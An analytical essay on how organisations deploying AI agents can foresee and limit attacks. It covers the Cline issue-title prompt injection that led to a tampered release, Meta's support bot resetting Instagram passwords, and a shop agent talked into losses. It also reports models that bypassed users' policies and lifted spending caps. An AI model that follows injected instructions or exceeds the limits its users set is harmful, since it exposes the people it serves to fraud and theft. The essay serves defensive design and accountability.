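Cline, a company that makes a programming agent, used Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports that anyone could submit on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), it set up this sorting agent on 21 December 2025 and let it run commands on the computer that handled the reports. On 1 January a security researcher, Adnan Khan, warned Cline that an outsider could use a report to take over the sorting agent and eventually reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline did not act until Khan made the weakness public on 9 February. It then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes, but it deleted the wrong credential, so an exposed one still worked.

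On 17 February someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's software that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. Cline withdrew that version after about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but fewer machines may have been affected if some people downloaded it twice.

Cline considers the harm small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody stole user data. But the intruder could have published something much worse. The general danger was foreseeable when Cline set up the agent, since the NCSC had published its warning 13 days earlier. The specific weakness was known from 1 January, and Cline left it open for another 39 days.

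Meta's case involved a simpler mistake. In March 2026 the company introduced an AI support assistant that could change users' accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Attackers used it to reset other people's Instagram passwords. They took over the Obama White House's dormant account, among others, and offered stolen account names for sale. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, dates the discovery to 31 May. The filing published by the Office of the Maine Attorney General (2026) dates the start to 17 April, 44 days earlier, and lists 20,225 people as affected. The true number may be lower, because the rightful owners may have made some of the resets that Meta counted, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

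Government Technology's *How many Instagram accounts were hacked using an AI support bot?* quotes Meta's explanation that a bug "in a separate code path" caused the problem. The system did not check that the email address someone supplied belonged to the account. If that explanation is right, the attackers did not need much skill at manipulating a language model. Impostors were asking human support staff to reset passwords long before AI agents existed, so Meta could foresee that people would try this on its assistant. Meta ran its own tool, so it probably knew more about it than a company that buys one. Even so, The Next Web reports that more users said they had lost their accounts the day after a spokesperson announced a fix.

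A deployer can't assume that an agent that behaved well in its developer's tests will behave as well with different customers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its own office in 2025, where employees talked it into steep discounts. An improved version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in the same office. But when the same system ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

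A deployer only has to foresee an attack in enough detail to choose a precaution that works against it. The first trial had already shown that customers would try to get goods cheaply, even if the researchers could not have anticipated their creative methods, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue. If the payment software had blocked any sale below cost, no story the customers invented would have got them the console. Similarly, Meta did not need to predict how attackers would word their requests, because a working email check would have stopped them all.

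### Deployers' duties in the EU

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of organisations that deploy high-risk systems. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, it will not apply before December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The main duties relevant to attackers, from the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, are to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
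- assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor it, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- suspend it, and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator, if there is reason to think it may present a risk even when used as instructed
- report any serious incident immediately, to the provider first

These duties are mostly to follow instructions and respond to problems. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act addresses misuse at this stage only indirectly, and that deployers do not have to anticipate or reduce novel malicious uses, such as an outsider hijacking an agent. They also worry that the Act requires so little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. But a deployer that had received a warning like Khan's would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspend the system.

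A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 26 would not cover it, but the shop could still be liable for negligence. A court may well treat the agencies' advice as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

The company may also have more duties than it expects. The Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that commissions its own agent could therefore be both provider and deployer, even though another company built the model. It also becomes the provider if it uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, for example by having its customer-service agent rank job applicants. A provider of a high-risk system has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, while an organisation that is only a deployer does not.

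### What developers have to tell them

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them a "good understanding" of the models' capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act doesn't specify how much detail this requires. A developer could report that its model performs well on many tasks and add only vague warnings, and the customer would have few ways to demand more. Providers of high-risk systems must also tell deployers what level of security to expect and which known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, could affect it. But a provider that built its system on someone else's model can pass on only what the developer has disclosed.

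A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose has a stronger right to information. The original provider must describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, supply technical documents and allow some testing. These duties do not apply if the provider has clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk purposes.

Where these rules don't apply, a deployer has to negotiate. It should ask for the worst test results as well as the average. In the privacy tests that Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe, an average would have hidden that the old model looked safe in ordinary use but did badly under attack. The deployer should also ask for advance notice of updates and for warnings about attacks on other customers. A large bank may get these terms, but a small shop will usually have to accept the standard contract.

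A developer may be unable to give its customers some information about a model because it has never run the relevant test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, for example, list leaks of one customer's data to another as a risk, but their tests for personal data did not yet cover them.

### A refund agent with limited powers

Suppose a large American retailer wants an agent, built on another company's model, to pay refunds. The staff first list who might attack it. The agencies' guidance includes two invented cases that can help. In one, an intruder gets into a connected scheduling tool and from there reaches the agents that handle refunds. In the other, a dishonest insider has an agent delete security records along with its normal work. The staff can also use real warnings. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports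 that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has warned of attackers abusing trusted business processes to trigger payments.

| Attacker | Likely method | Limit that does not depend on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Claims that a parcel never arrived | A check against delivery records, and a limit per customer |
| Organised gang | Makes the same claim from hundreds of accounts | A daily limit across all accounts |
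| Outsider | Hides an instruction in a review or a receipt | No power to pay on a stranger's instructions |
| Dishonest employee | Has the agent approve refunds and erase the evidence | Logs that the agent cannot change |
| Intruder at a supplier | Reaches the refund system through a connected tool | A fresh permission check for every payment |

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. A customer may request a refund for their own order, so an agent reading the customer's message should be able to do only that. Ordinary software then checks that the order exists, that it hasn't already been refunded and that the money will go back to the original card. A customer who hides an instruction in the message can then gain little more than they could have gained by lying.

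The agent can pay up to $50 for an order without approval, and an employee decides on anything larger. The limit has to apply to the whole order, or a fraudster could split a $400 claim into eight $50 claims. The agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The employee should check the order and delivery records instead of relying on the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing one. Reviewing 60 requests a day at three minutes each takes three hours, and a tired employee may start approving everything.

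**A cap on losses.** The agent can pay no more than 200 refunds a day. The most an attacker can take through it in a day is therefore

$50 × 200 = $10,000.

The retailer can calculate this limit without knowing how likely an attack is. The payment software must enforce the cap, because the model might not follow an instruction to stay within it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten leading models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed users' policies and lifted spending caps.

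The cap limits the loss per day, so the total also depends on how soon the staff notice. If an attack at the full rate went undetected for 44 days, the gap between the two dates in Meta's case, the retailer could lose $440,000. A thief who took only $500 a day would get $182,500 in a year without coming near the cap. The staff also need to compare refunds regularly with returned goods and delivery records.

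The retailer can use these figures to decide what to buy next. If it expects at most one full-scale attack a year and can stop it within a day, it would lose at most $10,000 a year, and a $50,000 filter would cost more than the refunds it prevented. If stopping the attack would take ten days, the possible loss rises to $100,000 and the filter might be worth buying, though faster detection might be cheaper. The calculation leaves out the theft of addresses, which the cap does not prevent. An attacker could also use up the day's 200 refunds on purpose, leaving honest customers to wait.

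**Logs.** The retailer records each payment, what the agent read beforehand and any action that the software refused. Refused actions are worth recording because, as David C notes, attackers will probably have to refine their methods, and their early failures may reveal them. The agencies warn that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, and that a hijacked agent's actions can look legitimate because they carry its trusted identity. A simple alert when refunds reach twice their usual number may therefore be more useful than a long log that nobody reads.

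Someone on every shift must be able to turn off the agent's ability to make payments without asking the developer. Customers' requests would then go to human staff. The retailer should rehearse this, including replacing the agent's credentials and testing that the old ones no longer work. Cline relied on a management page that showed no active credentials when one still worked.

### Known, predictable and unforeseeable threats

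A deployer can sort threats by how much it could have known about them, and expect different things of itself in each case.

| Threat | Example | What diligence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A researcher reports a weakness in the retailer's agent | Repair it or switch off the affected function, then check that this worked |
| Predictable in kind | Strangers put instructions in text that the agent reads | Limit permissions and losses so that the exact method matters less |
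| Unforeseeable | A type of attack that nobody has described | Notice unusual results, stop the agent, repair the damage and warn others |

A deployer has the least excuse when a threat is already known, but it can act on a warning only if someone responsible receives it. After its incident, Cline began setting up a formal process with deadlines for handling reports. A deployer with no engineers can at least publish an address for reports and make one person responsible for reading them.

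Organisations can now clearly foresee prompt injection as a type of attack, but its source can still surprise them. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to attack agents in this way. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company had been sending agents prompts to obtain local data and their operating instructions, as part of its measures against abuse. Alibaba Cloud says it will stop. Few retailers would have expected such an attack from a large technology company, but an agent without access to sensitive data could not have disclosed any, regardless of who attacked it.

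Unforeseeable attacks are probably rarer than companies suggest after an incident. Prompt injection may once have been an example, since the term dates only from 2022 and a company that deployed a language model in 2021 could hardly have planned for it. It would be unreasonable to blame a deployer for failing to prevent a kind of attack that no one had described, but people can still blame it for giving the agent far more power than its job required, because that made every attack worse, including unforeseen ones.

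Threats also move from one row to another, sometimes within days. A retailer that reviews its list once a year may still treat an attack as unforeseeable months after a cybersecurity agency publishes a warning about it.

### Judging deployers after an incident

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it can make a careful deployer look careless. Suppose the retailer's staff list 40 possible attacks, each with a 1% chance of happening in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is

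1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33.

In about one year in three, investigators will find an attack that the staff had listed but not fully prevented. The entry will look like an ignored warning, but before the attack it was one of 40 similar entries, and the retailer may not have been able to afford a separate defence against each.

A fair investigator would therefore look at the whole list, including the date of each entry, the cost of each precaution and the official advice available at the time. The investigator could also test foreseeability by asking outside experts who don't know which attack happened to rank the weaknesses in the agent's design. If most of them rank the weakness the attacker used near the top, the deployer probably should have foreseen it. This test works less well after a famous incident, because the experts will have read about it.

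Cline did badly even allowing for hindsight, because Khan's report singled out one weakness and removing the agent took only half an hour once the company decided to do it. Meta's case is harder to judge from the published facts. Competent engineers can overlook a bug in separate software, though a tool that resets passwords deserved particularly careful testing. If the resets came steadily from 17 April, Meta should have noticed them sooner, but if nearly all of them came in the last few days, it responded fairly quickly.

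The deployer's ignorance may also be someone else's fault. If a developer had known for a month that a trick worked on other customers' agents and told nobody, the retailer would deserve less blame for falling victim to it. It would deserve more if the developer had sent a warning and nobody at the retailer had read it.

Luck can also make a decision look better than it was. Cline's delay did little reported harm because the intruder installed a legitimate program, so people who judge decisions by their results may think the delay a minor lapse. But the company would have made the same decisions if the intruder had chosen to steal passwords from thousands of programmers.
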